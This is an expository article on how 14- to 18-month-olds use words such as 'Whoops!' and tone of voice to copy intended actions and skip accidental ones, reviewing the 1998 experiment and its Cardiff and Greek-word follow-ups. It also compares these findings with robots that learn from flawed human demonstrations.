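# How toddlers tell accidents from intended actions by what adults say and how they sound, and what robots and AI learners make of the same cues

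## Why a learner has to separate what was meant from what went wrong

Young children learn much of what they do with objects by copying other people. When an adult shows a toddler how a toy works, and does one thing on purpose and another by mistake, the toddler tends to copy the intended action and leave out the mistake. Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998) reported this selective imitation in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*. Psychologists disagree about whether such children grasp what the adult was trying to do or only notice that she sounded pleased at one moment and displeased at another. Engineers who train robots on human demonstrations face the same problem in practice, since people make mistakes while they demonstrate.

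Suppose a toy has a handle, a lever and a light. An adult pulls the handle, and then her hand bumps the lever. She says "Whoops!", and the light comes on. She gives the toy to a sixteen-month-old child, who wants to see the light again.

The movements alone don't show him which action to copy. Her hand touched two parts of the toy, both parts moved, and the light followed. If anything, the timing favours the lever, because the light came on straight after the bump. The only evidence against the lever is the word "Whoops!" and the way she said it. She said it after the bump, so the child has to work out that it refers to the lever and not to the handle or the light. In machine learning, matching a signal to the earlier action it refers to is called credit assignment.

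A child who copies only the handle is also trusting that the adult knows how the toy works. That trust is usually justified, but perhaps the lever works the light and the handle does nothing, in which case the adult's mistake was the useful part. A child could therefore work out what the adult meant to do without knowing what made the light come on, or the reverse.

### Intended actions, accidents and failed attempts

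In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) distinguish goals from intentions. A goal is a person's idea of the state of affairs she wants. An intention is the plan of action she commits to in order to achieve that goal, and it includes the goal itself. The distinction matters because the same movement can belong to different plans. For example, someone who cuts up a box may be opening it or making kindling.

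Pulling the toy's handle to turn on the light is an intended action, and bumping the lever is an accident. If the demonstrator pulls the handle but her fingers slip off before it moves, that is a failed attempt. Tomasello and colleagues distinguish failed attempts from accidents by their results. A failed attempt does not produce the change the person wanted, while an accident causes something she did not intend. When deciding what to copy, it helps to consider whether the movement was intended as well. The demonstrator meant to pull the handle, even though her fingers slipped, but she did not mean to touch the lever.

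In real cases, a single movement can be partly intended and partly accidental. A man who knocks over a glass while reaching for the salt meant to reach but didn't mean to hit the glass. Even in a failed attempt, the slip of the fingers is a small accident within an intended action. The distinction is still useful because a learner should complete what the adult was trying to do in a failed attempt, but should not copy an accidental movement. In Meltzoff's (1995) *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, 18-month-olds completed the action after watching an adult try and fail. Looking for success won't help a learner recognize the accident in the toy scene, because a light comes on after it.

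To recognise the bump as an accident, a child would seem to need at least the idea of a goal, because an accident is a departure from what somebody was trying to do. A child might need much less understanding merely to avoid the lever. Tomasello and colleagues describe how understanding of other people's actions grows during infancy. Infants see early on that people move by themselves. Later they understand that a person pursues a goal, notices whether she has reached it and keeps trying if she has not, and later still that she chooses one plan over another for a reason.

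### The word, the tone and the feeling

The demonstrator's "Whoops!" carries verbal, prosodic and affective cues at once. The verbal cue is the word itself, which helps only a child who has learned roughly when people use it. Prosody is the sound of speech apart from the words. Sakkalou (2007), in *Fourteen- to 18-Month-Olds Infer Intentions From Intonation*, includes pitch, duration and loudness in it. The affective cue is the sign of feeling in her voice or on her face, such as satisfaction, surprise or annoyance. Psychologists call how positive or negative such an expression is its valence.

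Prosody and feeling overlap, because a voice shows feeling largely through its pitch, length and loudness. But speakers also use pitch to invite someone else to talk, which need not express emotion, and a wince shows feeling without a sound. Words and tone can also conflict, as in sarcasm. Sakkalou argues that, besides emotions, tone can reveal intentions, desires and beliefs, but suspects that listeners find these harder to recognise than happiness or sadness, particularly without context.

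In ordinary life the cues occur together because they have a common source. According to Tomasello and colleagues, a person who acts keeps checking the result against her goal and often reacts to what she finds, with happiness at a success, disappointment at a failure and surprise at an accident. The same reaction can show in her words, voice and face. After a failure she also tends to try again, often in a different way, which gives an onlooker another cue.

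Adults usually give the word, the tone and the facial expression together, which helps the child. If he does not know the word, he can go by the tone, and if he was looking at the toy and missed the adult's face, he still heard her. But the combination makes it hard for a psychologist to tell why the child responds as he does. Suppose he hears "Whoops!" as an adult moves a toy's lever, and he then pulls the handle and ignores the lever. He may know what "Whoops!" means, or he may not know the word but recognise the tone of a mishap. He may also like the lever less because he heard something unpleasant while looking at it. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations only by separating the cues.

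Sakkalou's review of earlier work suggests that children rely on different cues from adults as they grow. Mothers speaking English, German, French or Italian all tend to use a high, wide-ranging pitch that rises and falls when they approve of something, and a lower, flatter one when they forbid it, so tone can inform an infant who knows no words. In the first year, infants facing a strange toy or an apparent drop respond more to an adult's voice than to her face. Words gain influence in the second year as vocabulary grows, and four-year-olds who hear a cheerful sentence in an unhappy voice judge the speaker's feelings by the words. By about ten, children go by the tone again. Toddlers of 14 to 18 months are therefore still changing how they use these cues, and two children of the same age could choose not to copy the same accident for different reasons, one because of the tone and the other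 because of the words.

### Ways of learning from somebody else's actions

In everyday speech, "imitation" covers almost any copying, and researchers have not agreed on a much narrower definition. Sieber, Czarnomski and colleagues (2025), in *The Relation Between Goal‐Predictive Gaze Behavior and Imitation*, sort most definitions into two groups. Under the broad definition, an infant imitates whenever she copies behaviour she has observed, while under the narrow one she must copy the means somebody used to reach a particular goal. A child who copies an accidental bump along with the intended pull has imitated very well by the broad definition, but by the narrow one he has made a mistake, because the bump was not a means to the goal.

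In *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, Carpenter and Call avoid some of this difficulty by asking what the learner takes from the demonstration. They list the action, the result, the goal and the context, and define the traditional terms as combinations of the first three. Each combination gives a different prediction for the child with the handle and the lever.

*Imitation* in the narrow sense, which Carpenter and Call term imitative learning, means copying the action, the result and the goal together. The child pulls the handle as the adult did because he wants the light and understands that she pulled it to get the light. He leaves out the bump because she didn't intend it. If she had said "There!" after both actions, we would expect him to copy both.

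*Mimicry* is copying an action without understanding what it was for. Regardless of what the adult said, a mimicking child pulls the handle and then bumps the lever as the adult accidentally did, perhaps with the same awkward hand movement. This is the easiest possibility to rule out, because a child who reliably skips the accident is not mimicking.

*Emulation* is reproducing the result by whatever means. The child has seen that this toy lights up, and he tries to make it light up. Usage varies here too. Nielsen (2006), in *Copying Actions and Copying Outcomes*, counts a child as emulating if he understands the goal but finds his own method, and also describes an older sense in which the child need only learn something about the object. Carpenter and Call reserve the term *goal emulation* for reproducing what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, whether or not she achieved it. On any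 of these definitions, a child who cares only about the light has no reason to prefer the handle, because "Whoops!" was a comment on the adult's conduct and gave no information about how the toy worked. If he prefers either part, it may well be the lever, since the light came on right after it moved. An experimenter therefore has to vary the order, so that the accident comes last in some demonstrations and first in others.

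*Stimulus enhancement* requires the least of the child. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, describe it as a process in which watching somebody handle an object draws the onlooker's attention to the relevant parts. When attention is drawn to a place, the process is called local enhancement. The child learns nothing about the action itself. According to *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, whatever he then achieves comes from chance or trial and error. In its simplest form, this account predicts that he will fiddle with the handle and the lever more than a child who saw no demonstration, and will favour neither.

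In a less simple form of enhancement, a voice can direct attention just as a hand can. A satisfied "There!" might make the handle more attractive, and an unhappy "Whoops!" might put the child off the lever. Attention plus a liking for pleasant sounds would then produce exactly what narrow imitation predicts. But a startled cry might instead make the lever the most interesting thing on the table. Enhancement therefore makes no firm prediction about an accident until somebody specifies how tone affects attention.

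Huang and colleagues point out that nobody can observe an intention, so a researcher can conclude that a child has read one only after ruling out other ways the child could have arrived at the same behaviour. They apply this argument to failed attempts. When an adult tries and fails to drop a string of beads into a cylinder, the beads touch the rim, and seeing the two objects meet may be enough to give a child the idea of putting the beads inside.

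A demonstration with one intended and one accidental action is less open to this objection. The adult handles both parts, the same light follows both actions, and a careful experimenter can make the two movements look alike. If the order also varies, enhancement and emulation alone give a learner no basis for choosing between the actions. The adult still sounds different in each case, however, and most of the disagreement about toddlers concerns that difference.

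### Robots that copy people

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a robot or program by giving it examples of the task. Often the person steers the robot's arm by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the arm's movements. The commonest way to use such recordings is behaviour cloning, which fits a policy, a rule that turns what the robot's sensors register into its next movement, to the recorded examples. In the standard form that the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives for policies that assign probabilities to actions, training looks for the settings $\theta$ that minimise

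$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the sensors registered at moment $t$, $a_t$ is what the demonstrator did, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that action. Every recorded moment enters the sum on the same terms. A bumped lever counts as much as a pulled handle, which makes plain behaviour cloning a close relative of mimicry.

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) points out that imitation learning assumes the demonstrations are worth imitating. *LOPAL* (2026) warns that robots naively copying flawed demonstrations may reproduce the flaws, and that even a good demonstration can contain bad stretches. In *REDIRECT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to put one cup inside another. It succeeded in all 20 trials when trained on 100 good demonstrations, but in only 5 of 20 when the training also included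 30 demonstrations that ended in an unsteady release.

A designer can also give the program a reward function, a numerical score that the program learns to maximize. For the toy, the score might be one point whenever the light is on. This resembles emulation and has the same flaw, because the bump earns the point if the light comes on after it. *$R^3$* (2026) includes a similar recorded example, in which an expert told a robot to move a blue cube, the robot pushed a different block by mistake, and the push completed the task. That run would score well under a reward based only on completion.

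Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, find a related weakness in scores that programs learn from recordings. Many are built on the assumption that a successful demonstration gets steadily closer to its goal, so they give too much credit to the moments around a mistake. Qin and colleagues had people mark the points at which a demonstrator began to correct an error, and trained a score that dips there and recovers afterwards. They used changes in this score to give each stretch of a demonstration a weight between 0 and 1 before cloning it, so that the program imitated selectively. Average success on four tasks rose from 41 to 80 percent.

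The improvement depended on someone going through the recordings and marking the corrections. Zhang and colleagues needed only a label on each whole demonstration that contained a flaw, and their program then had to find where the movement went wrong. A demonstrator who says "Whoops!" marks the mistake herself, at about the right moment and without extra work, though the robot, like the child, still has to work out which movement she was talking about.

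## The 1998 experiment with "There!" and "Woops!"

Carpenter and colleagues tested twenty infants between 14 and 18 months old. Each infant watched an adult do two things to a toy, after which something interesting happened, such as lights flashing. The adult said "There!" after an action she presented as deliberate and "Woops!" after one she presented as a mistake. Then the infant had a turn. Overall, the infants copied almost twice as many intended actions as accidental ones. Carpenter and colleagues concluded that children under 18 months may understand something about other people's intentions. They also made a stronger claim, that this understanding is the first step towards adult social cognition and a basis for learning language.

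Each toy had two movable parts, but neither produced the end result. An experimenter switched it on from a hidden control soon after the second action, whichever action that was. A child examining the toy would therefore have found no mechanical reason to prefer one part to the other.

Failed-attempt tasks lack this protection, because the objects themselves can suggest what to do. *Infants show stability of goal-directed imitation* (Sakkalou, Ellis-Davies and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which Huang, Heyes and Charman showed some infants only how the objects looked before and after the action, with nobody touching them. These infants performed the action as often as infants who had watched an adult try and fail. However, the two-action task is easier in one respect, because the child only has to leave out one of two actions he has seen, rather than produce one he has never seen,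 as he must after a failed attempt.

### What each order rules out

Carpenter and colleagues used three orders. In the accidental-intentional order, the adult says "Woops!" after the first action and "There!" after the second, and then the lights come on. A child who always copied the last action before the lights would copy the intended action in this order, but the accidental one in the intentional-accidental order. A child who always copied the first action would do the reverse. If children see both orders equally often, either habit yields as many accidental actions as intended ones, so neither can produce an overall preference.

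The intentional-accidental order also tests how a child connects the words to the actions. "There!" comes between the two movements, so the child has to apply it to the one that just ended, not the one about to begin. A child who applied each word to the next movement would take "There!" to mean that the accidental movement was intended.

These two orders don't show whether toddlers are willing to do more than one action in a turn. A child who only performs one action will leave something out of every demonstration, whatever the adult says. In the intentional-intentional order, the adult says "There!" both times. A child who is following the adult's intentions should now copy both actions, and more often than when one was a mistake. This order also kept the adult from making a mistake with every toy. The comparison is valid only if the lights don't depend on both actions. If they do, a child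 may add the second action merely because nothing happened after the first.

### One toy from demonstration to score

Sakkalou repeated the experiment in Cardiff with the same English words and toys built on the same plan. One was a wooden box with a puppet behind a window. The front had a part that rolled and a part that lifted.

The infant sits on his mother's lap at a table. He has already played with a warm-up toy that needs only one action and plays music, and he knows by now that he will get a turn. The experimenter did not say "There!" or "Woops!" during the warm-up.

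In the intentional-accidental order, the experimenter rolls the first part and says "There!" in a satisfied voice. After a short delay, she lifts the other part and says "Woops!", sounding surprised and dissatisfied. Half a second to a second later, she makes the puppet dance with her right hand behind the box. Her face stays pleasant but neutral. The infant takes a turn, then she repeats the demonstration and the infant takes another. With other infants, she marks the lifting as intended and the rolling as accidental, or lifts before she rolls. These variations help distinguish toddlers who understood which action she intended from those who just liked rolling things.

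The rule for the puppet changes when the infant takes his turn. It now dances only if he performs the intended action, one to two seconds afterward, whether or not he also performs the accidental one. The table below shows how each possible response counts if rolling was the intended action and came first. The last column gives the share of turns on which the Cardiff infants responded in each way, across all toys and both orders.

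| What the infant does | Category | Intended actions copied | Accidental actions copied | Does the puppet dance? | Share of turns in Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls | Intended only | 1 | 0 | Yes | 51.6% |
| Lifts | Accidental only | 0 | 1 | No | 32.3% |
| Rolls, then lifts | Both, in the order shown | 1 | 1 | Yes | 8.7% |
| Lifts, then rolls | Both, in reverse order | 1 | 1 | Yes | 7.4% |
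| Neither | No response | 0 | 0 | No | Left out |

The main result, found by adding up the rows, is that the 22 infants copied the intended action more often (67.7 percent of their turns) than the accidental one (48.4 percent). Turns in which infants copied both actions add the same amount to each total, so the gap is about 19 percentage points whether or not we include them.

This preference is smaller than in 1998, at about 1.4 intended actions for every accidental one. The estimate is also imprecise because the infants varied so much, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 34 points. The thesis reports p < .01, but its test statistic, F(1, 20) = 7.22, corresponds to about .014.

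The toddlers copied exactly what they saw on fewer than one turn in eleven, so they were not mimicking everything. But on almost a third of turns they copied only the accident. When an infant performed just one action, it was the intended one about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Sakkalou also left out the intentional-intentional order, so we can't tell whether infants who performed one action would have performed two if the adult had meant both.

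Infants above and below sixteen and a half months didn't differ reliably in how much they copied overall, but this comparison doesn't show whether they were equally selective. When Sakkalou later replaced the English words with unfamiliar ones, only the older half of the group showed a clear preference. An average across 14- to 18-month-olds may therefore depend heavily on the oldest infants.

### What the reward could have taught

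The end result followed only the intended action, so the procedure rewarded infants for doing what the experimenters hoped to see. Carpenter and colleagues raised this problem themselves. An infant who ignored "Woops!" might lift the wrong part on his first turn, find that nothing happened, and roll the other part on his second. That would help him with only one toy, because the next toy has different parts. Over several toys, though, he might learn that the action paired with "There!" produces the result, without understanding what the word indicates about the adult.

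Toddlers who are learning about a particular toy should improve between their first and second turns with it, while those learning a general rule about "There!" should improve between the first toy and the last. Carpenter and colleagues made both comparisons. A later study of autistic preschoolers repeated them, and its typically developing toddlers showed no improvement on either. In Sakkalou's study with unfamiliar words, the older toddlers favoured the intended action on their first turn, before any reward could have taught them to.

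Sakkalou and colleagues give another reason to doubt that infants learn the preference during the session. They gave 37 infants, about 14 months old, eight turns each under the same reward rule, with tone of voice as the only cue. On average, the infants performed the intended action 5.41 times and the accidental action 5.05 times, a difference well within chance, and they did no better on the eighth turn than on the first. Older toddlers may learn faster, but eight turns of reward were evidently not enough to create a preference at 14 months.

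The reward could also affect what a toddler does within a single turn, and comparing early turns with late ones would not reveal this. Suppose a toddler ignores the words and tries one of the two parts at random. He stops if the puppet dances, and sometimes tries the other part if it doesn't. He would then use only the intended part in 50 percent of his turns. The other half would begin with the accidental part. If he went on to the intended part in a third of those, he would use only the accidental part in 33 percent of all his turns and both parts in 17 percent.

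The Cardiff figures were 52, 32 and 16. The imaginary toddler's double responses would also split evenly between the order shown and the reverse, as the Cardiff infants' nearly did. If he were more persistent and always tried the other part, he would perform the intended action on every turn and the accidental action on half of them, so he would copy twice as many intended actions as accidental ones without listening to what the adult said.

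Real infants may not have behaved that way, since a group in which some children understood the adult and others chose at random could produce the same averages. Sakkalou and colleagues tested 14-month-olds under the same rule and found no clear gap, so the rule doesn't create a preference in every group of infants. Still, because of the rule, the totals alone are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem.

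Carpenter and colleagues took a precaution that partly helps. In the intentional-accidental order, the experimenter waited two seconds after the child performed the intended action before turning on the end result, which gave the child time to add the accidental action. A toddler who moves quickly from one part to the other would then do both, whichever he touched first. But one who pauses to see what happens would still be more likely to try again after starting with the accidental part than after starting with the intended one.

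A better test would count only the first part each child touched, because the child's own actions have not yet produced a result or failed to. Toddlers should start with the intended part half the time if they ignore the words, and more often if they heed them. The combined Cardiff percentages don't show which part children touched first, because a child who copied both actions in order began with the accident in one kind of demonstration and with the intended action in the other.

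### Movements and faces

The adult in the 1998 experiment could not make her intended and accidental actions look quite the same. The accidental movements were slightly quicker and jerkier, and some expression remained on her face. This hardly matters if the question is whether toddlers recognise accidents at all, since real accidents often look like that and a jerky movement is good evidence of one. It matters more if the jerkiness made the action harder to follow, because a toddler who couldn't quite see what the hand had done might leave that action out for reasons unrelated to anyone's intentions. The visible differences also make it harder to attribute the effect to the voice alone.

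Sakkalou tested whether intentional and accidental actions could be told apart by the experimenter's movements and facial expressions alone. Halfway through the Cardiff study, a coder watched six of the recorded sessions with the sound off and judged whether each action looked intentional or accidental. The coder was right 58 percent of the time. Infants had responded correctly to 57 percent of the actions the coder judged correctly and 40 percent of those the coder misjudged. This association was not statistically significant, which Sakkalou took to suggest that the infants had been attending to the words.

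Six sessions contain at most 48 demonstrations. With that many, random guessing would match or beat the coder's 58 percent about one time in six, so the coder may have seen nothing useful. But a coder who could tell the actions apart two times in three could easily have scored the same. The infants' results also lean the way we would expect if they were picking up something visible. This check makes me fairly confident that there was no obvious visual giveaway, but much less confident that there was no slight one.

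The check also cannot separate the word from the tone, because the experimenter spoke each word in a matching tone and the coder, working with the sound off, heard neither.

### Later repetitions

The preference for copying intended actions has appeared again in small samples. The Cardiff infants showed it, and the typically developing toddlers in the study of autistic preschoolers copied twice as many intended actions as accidental ones. Sakkalou left out 11 of the 33 infants who began the Cardiff study. Two grew restless, four had English as a second language, and the other five were excluded because the experimenter made an error, a parent interfered or a toy broke.

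As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a large replication of the experiment, or a preregistered one, in which researchers commit to an analysis before collecting data. The size of the preference and the age at which it begins are therefore still uncertain.

*The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* examines a measure of social understanding for children from birth to 47 months that includes a much shorter version of the task. The experimenter flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a purple button on the front and says "There!". The flap opens mechanically and reveals a fish. A child earns the point by pressing the button and leaving the flap alone.

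Because this version uses one toy and one order, it loses most of the safeguards of the 1998 design. The button is the last thing the adult touches before the fish appears, so a child could pass by copying the last action or by pressing the button because he likes buttons. A child who understood "Whoops!" might still reach for the flap, since it opens to show the fish and he may want to see the fish again.

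## Tone of voice without familiar words

In the 1998 experiment and its Cardiff repetition, each word was spoken in a matching tone, so toddlers could have relied on either the word or the tone. Sakkalou and her supervisor, Merideth Gattis, replaced the English words with Greek ones to find out whether tone alone was enough. They published the work in 2012 as *Infants infer intentions from prosody*, and Sakkalou's thesis describes it in detail.

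### "Ochi" and "Nato"

The experimenter used the same toys and procedure, but now said "Ochi" after one action and "Nato" after the other. In Greek, "ochi" means "no" and "na to" means roughly "there it is". The infants could not use these meanings because none of them had heard Greek before, according to Medical Xpress' *English or Greek, toddlers watch the tone* (2012).

Infants might still have liked the sound of one word better. The experimenter therefore said "Nato" in a satisfied tone and "Ochi" in a dissatisfied tone to 21 infants, and swapped the tones for another 20. Infants who always copied the action paired with "Nato" would copy the intended action in the first group and the accidental action in the second, so liking one word better would not produce an overall preference for intended actions.

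Toddlers can evidently prefer copying intended actions to accidental ones without knowing the words an adult says. The 41 infants copied the intended action on 75.4 percent of their turns and the accidental action on 47.6 percent, a gap of about 28 percentage points, compared with 19 in the Cardiff study with English words. When an infant performed only one action, it was the intended one 68 percent of the time.

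It is harder to tell whether familiar words add anything. Gattis told Medical Xpress that the two languages gave "exactly the same results", and a direct comparison in the thesis found no reliable difference. But the two studies had only 22 and 41 infants, so the comparison could have missed the English words strengthening the preference by about 10 points or weakening it by more than 20. The article also reports 84 infants, while the thesis analyses 63, so the published version either added some or included some who had dropped out.

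A more precise test would pair a word with a conflicting tone, such as a satisfied "Whoops!". Sakkalou describes a study by Margaret Friend that did this with approval and disapproval. An adult commented on new toys, and sometimes her voice and face contradicted her words. On average, 15-month-olds followed the voice and face, but those who understood more words tended to follow the words. Toddlers with larger vocabularies may therefore rely on the word "Whoops!" when they know it and on the tone when they don't.

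The infants might also have noticed something about the experimenter's hands or face. As in the English study, a coder watched some of the sessions with the sound off and guessed which actions were accidents. The coder saw twelve sessions instead of six and was right 48 percent of the time. Someone who could judge two-thirds of the actions correctly would almost never score so low over that many demonstrations, so an obvious visual cue is unlikely.

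### Older and younger toddlers

Sakkalou divided the infants by age, at 16 months and 8 days. The 22 older infants copied only the intended action on 57 percent of their turns and only the accidental one on 20 percent. For the 19 younger infants, the figures were 47 and 30 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain.

These data do not establish that toddlers begin to use tone in this way at about 16 months, because the two age groups did not differ reliably (p was about .07). The younger infants' gap of 17 points was nearly as large as the 19 points that the whole English group showed on the same measure, and 19 infants may have been too few to confirm it. The review *Prosody in the Auditory and Visual Domains* puts the ability at around 15 months, which is more precise than these data allow.

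The older infants' first turns help address one doubt about the 1998 procedure, that the toy itself might have taught infants which action to copy. On the first turn, .63 of the older infants copied only the intended action and .15 copied only the accidental one. Together with the reported test statistics, these proportions correspond to 12 and 3 of the 19 children, and the other 4 did both. Among the younger infants, 4 copied only the intended action, 8 copied only the accidental one and 5 did both.

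Even within that first turn, the toy could have prompted a child who began with the accidental part to try the other. At least 12 of the 19 older infants began with the intended part, but if all 19 had chosen at random, 12 or more would have done so about 18 percent of the time. The first turns are therefore good evidence against gradual learning but much weaker evidence that tone guided the choice.

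### Filmed hands and recorded voices

In the live experiment, the experimenter had to reproduce the right tone each time, so Sakkalou next filmed the demonstrations so that every infant would hear the same two recordings. Twenty adults listened to 40 recordings of the Greek words and judged whether each sounded intentional or accidental. She kept one "Nato", which 85 percent of the adults judged intentional, and one "Ochi", which all of them judged accidental.

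The film showed only an arm and hand. The hand worked one part of the toy with a neutral movement, let go and paused beside it while the voice spoke, then did the same with the other part. The two actions were about four seconds apart, longer than in the live version, to give younger infants more time to take in each one. After the hand left the picture, the end result appeared, and the experimenter lifted the real toy onto the table for the infant to try.

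Infants often copy less from a screen than from a person in the room, so the film might have made the task harder. Even so, 20 infants with an average age of about 17 months copied 79 percent of the intended actions and 53 percent of the accidental ones. Another 20 infants, aged about 14 months, copied 71 and 56 percent. The younger group's difference was only just significant (p = .046), and it was no longer distinguishable from chance when Sakkalou compared only the turns on which the infants had performed a single action.

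In the films, "Nato" was always the intended word and "Ochi" always the accidental one, so an infant who liked the sound of "Nato" would have seemed to understand the tone. The live experiment reduces this worry because the experimenter swapped the words.

The reward is a bigger problem, because the toy again worked only after the intended action. This time, though, the thesis reports the average order of the infants' own actions separately for each kind of demonstration, so one can work out which part they touched first, before the toy had responded to anything they did.

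| | 14-month-olds | 17-month-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Intended actions copied | 71% | 79% |
| Accidental actions copied | 56% | 53% |
| Turns that began with the intended part | 57% | 58% |
| After beginning with the accidental part, went on to the intended one | 36% | 66% |
| After beginning with the intended part, went on to the accidental one | 27% | 19% |

The last three figures for the 17-month-olds leave out one toy because its lid was hard to notice on the film and most infants ignored it.

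Both groups began with the intended part slightly more often than chance, and the older infants were no better at this than the younger ones. But when they began with the accidental part, 17-month-olds went on to the intended part about two-thirds of the time, and 14-month-olds little more than a third of the time. The older infants may have remembered the satisfied tone and corrected themselves, or they may just have been quicker to try something else when a toy did nothing. The usual totals don't show whether a child understands the demonstrator better or is better at getting a toy to work.

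The later study of 37 infants aged about 14 months found no clear preference from tone alone. It had nearly twice as many infants as this one, so the younger group's small effect in the films may have been due to chance.

### The sound of the two tones

Sakkalou measured 116 of the experimenter's utterances, half marking intended actions and half marking accidents, to describe what the infants had heard in the live experiment. On average, the utterances for intended actions were higher in pitch, louder and longer. Those for accidents covered a wider range of pitch. The pitch typically fell on a word marking an intended action and rose on one marking an accident, a little as it does in a question.

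In the films' two recordings, the intended "Nato" was again higher than the accidental "Ochi", with an average pitch of 374 hertz against 337, and again longer. But this time the intended word had the wider pitch range, about 275 hertz against 112. Its melody rose and then levelled off, while the accidental word stayed fairly flat, with a tiny break in the middle that made it sound unexpected.

If infants used the same cue in both experiments, it could have been higher pitch or greater length. It can't have been a wide pitch range, because that marked the accident in one experiment and the intended action in the other. A simple rule about rising and falling melodies doesn't fit both experiments either. But a response to higher pitch or greater length wouldn't prove that infants heard an intention, since a high voice can also convey approval.

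Perhaps infants don't rely on any single feature. Adults probably don't identify a surprised "oh" by pitch alone, and infants may likewise combine pitch, length and loudness, or notice a quality of the voice that none of these measurements captures. To find out, an experimenter would have to alter one feature of a recording at a time. Sakkalou proposed using computer-generated speech for this.

### Watching for the wrong action

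An infant who understands the tone may still copy the wrong action, because he has to remember which part the voice referred to, move his hand to it and resist the other, equally tempting part. Sakkalou tried to remove these demands by measuring only how long infants looked at a film.

Twelve infants aged about 14 months each watched the puppet toy up to ten times. Each time, a hand performed two actions, the voice marked one as intended and the other as accidental, and then the puppet danced. Each infant then saw one new film, without the voice, in which the hand performed only one of the actions and the puppet danced again. Half the infants saw the action that the voice had marked as intended, and the other half saw the accidental one.

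The reasoning was that infants look longer at events they don't expect, so an infant who had connected the satisfied tone with making the puppet dance should look longer when it danced after the accidental action alone.

After the puppet appeared, the infants who had seen the accidental action looked for an average of 13.56 seconds, and those who had seen the intended action looked for 7.72 seconds. Both groups had watched the earlier films for roughly 23 seconds each time, so one group was not simply more attentive than the other.

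This result is fragile because each group had only six infants. The thesis reports it as significant at the 5 percent level, but the calculation uses 11 degrees of freedom, when two groups of six give only 10. Correcting this raises p from just under .05 to about .051. That change hardly matters, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from zero to almost 12 seconds.

A larger sample would have fixed another weakness in the design. Sakkalou prepared eight versions of the films so that neither the order of the actions nor the choice of part would favour one group, but twelve infants cannot be divided evenly among eight versions. An infant who ignored the voice might still expect the puppet after whichever action had come last in the earlier films, because the puppet had always followed it closely. If the accidental action had more often come first for the infants who later saw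 it on its own, they would have looked longer for that reason.

Even a firm result would not show what the infants had understood. Sakkalou acknowledges that they might have noticed a mismatch without attributing an intention to the demonstrator. She suggests repeating the test with 8-month-olds, who are probably too young to reason about intentions. If the younger infants also looked longer at the same film, a simpler explanation would become more likely for the 14-month-olds.

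### Other intentions and other speakers

Younger infants can use the way an adult speaks to work out what she wants from them. In *Twelve-month-olds understand social intentions based on prosody and gesture shape* (Esteve-Gibert, Prieto and Liszkowski, 2016), adults directed an infant's attention to an object to request it, to share their interest in it, or to tell the infant about something hidden. In the second experiment, the adults used the same words and changed only their tone and the shape of their hand. The 12-month-olds mostly offered the object when the adult was requesting it, looked at it when she was sharing her interest, and searched when she was informing them.

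These infants were younger than the ones who had trouble with the toys, but their task was easier in some ways. The adult spoke to them about an object while indicating it, whereas infants in the toy task had to match each tone to the right one of two movements. The hand shapes also helped the 12-month-olds, so Esteve-Gibert and colleagues did not show that tone alone would have been enough.

Tone can reveal a speaker's intention even in a language the listener doesn't know, though the cue is often weak. In *Prosodic Cues Support Inferences About the Question's Pedagogical Intent*, Bascandziev, Shafto and Bonawitz (2025) played questions in Macedonian to 128 English speakers in the United States. The listeners judged whether the speaker was asking to teach or to find out the answer. They were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

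Children found a similar task in English very hard. They heard two people ask the same question and had to say which one was teaching. Four-year-olds were right 49 percent of the time, five-year-olds 54 percent and six-year-olds 56 percent. The toddlers in Cardiff managed with tone what these four-year-olds could not, but they heard the same voice produce both tones within seconds and only had to reach for a toy. The older children had to compare two different voices and make a deliberate judgement about what each speaker knew.

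The Cardiff tones were probably also much clearer than most of what toddlers hear at home. The experimenter acted them out in the exaggerated style that adults use with infants, and for the films Sakkalou chose recordings that adults found easy to classify. Tones that are not acted can be hard to classify. When Bascandziev and colleagues recorded parents who did not know that the study was about tone, listeners could tell the parents' teaching questions from their real ones only 53 percent of the time. A genuine cry of "Whoops!" may well be easier to recognise than a teaching question, but the Cardiff experiments did not test toddlers with the sounds people make when they really knock something over.

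All these toy experiments came from one laboratory, and the voices in them varied little. In the films, every infant heard the same two recordings. Bascandziev and colleagues note that some speakers mark their intentions more clearly than others, so toddlers might do better or worse with a different demonstrator.

The use of Greek words also doesn't show that the tones work across languages, because all the infants lived in or near Cardiff. Infants growing up in Athens or Tokyo might hear the same tones differently. According to work by Anne Fernald that Sakkalou cites, several European languages share similar melodies for praise and prohibition, but the Japanese melodies are less similar.

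## Whether a pleased or displeased voice is enough

Adults usually sound pleased when they say "There!" and less pleased when they say "Whoops!". A toddler could therefore copy the actions that came with a pleasant voice and skip those that came with an unpleasant one, without considering what the adult was trying to do. This valence explanation accounts for the 1998 result, the Cardiff repetition and the experiments with Greek words, because the adult sounded more satisfied with the intended action in all of them.

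Toddlers can do everything this explanation requires. According to research that Sakkalou reviews, infants of about five months can tell happy, sad and angry voices apart, at least when they also see a face. A pleasant tone can also affect infants after it has ended. In *I don't like the tone of your voice* (2015), infants heard recordings of people speaking emotionally, then controlled how long they listened to the same people speaking neutrally. They listened longer to people who had sounded positive before. If tone can make a speaker more attractive, it might also make a handle more attractive.

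When 18-month-olds watch an adult do two things to a toy, looking pleased during one and displeased during the other, they tend to start with the action that seemed to please her. Only that action becomes more common than usual, so her pleasure seems to attract them more than her displeasure puts them off.

To find out whether toddlers also use intention, an experimenter has to separate it from feeling. She can sound equally pleased after both actions, but in a tone that suggests she meant only one. Toddlers who go by feeling should copy both equally, while those who go by intention should still favour the intended one. Alternatively, someone can react with displeasure to a clearly intended action, which toddlers should avoid if they go by feeling and copy if they go by intention.

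### Two equally positive tones

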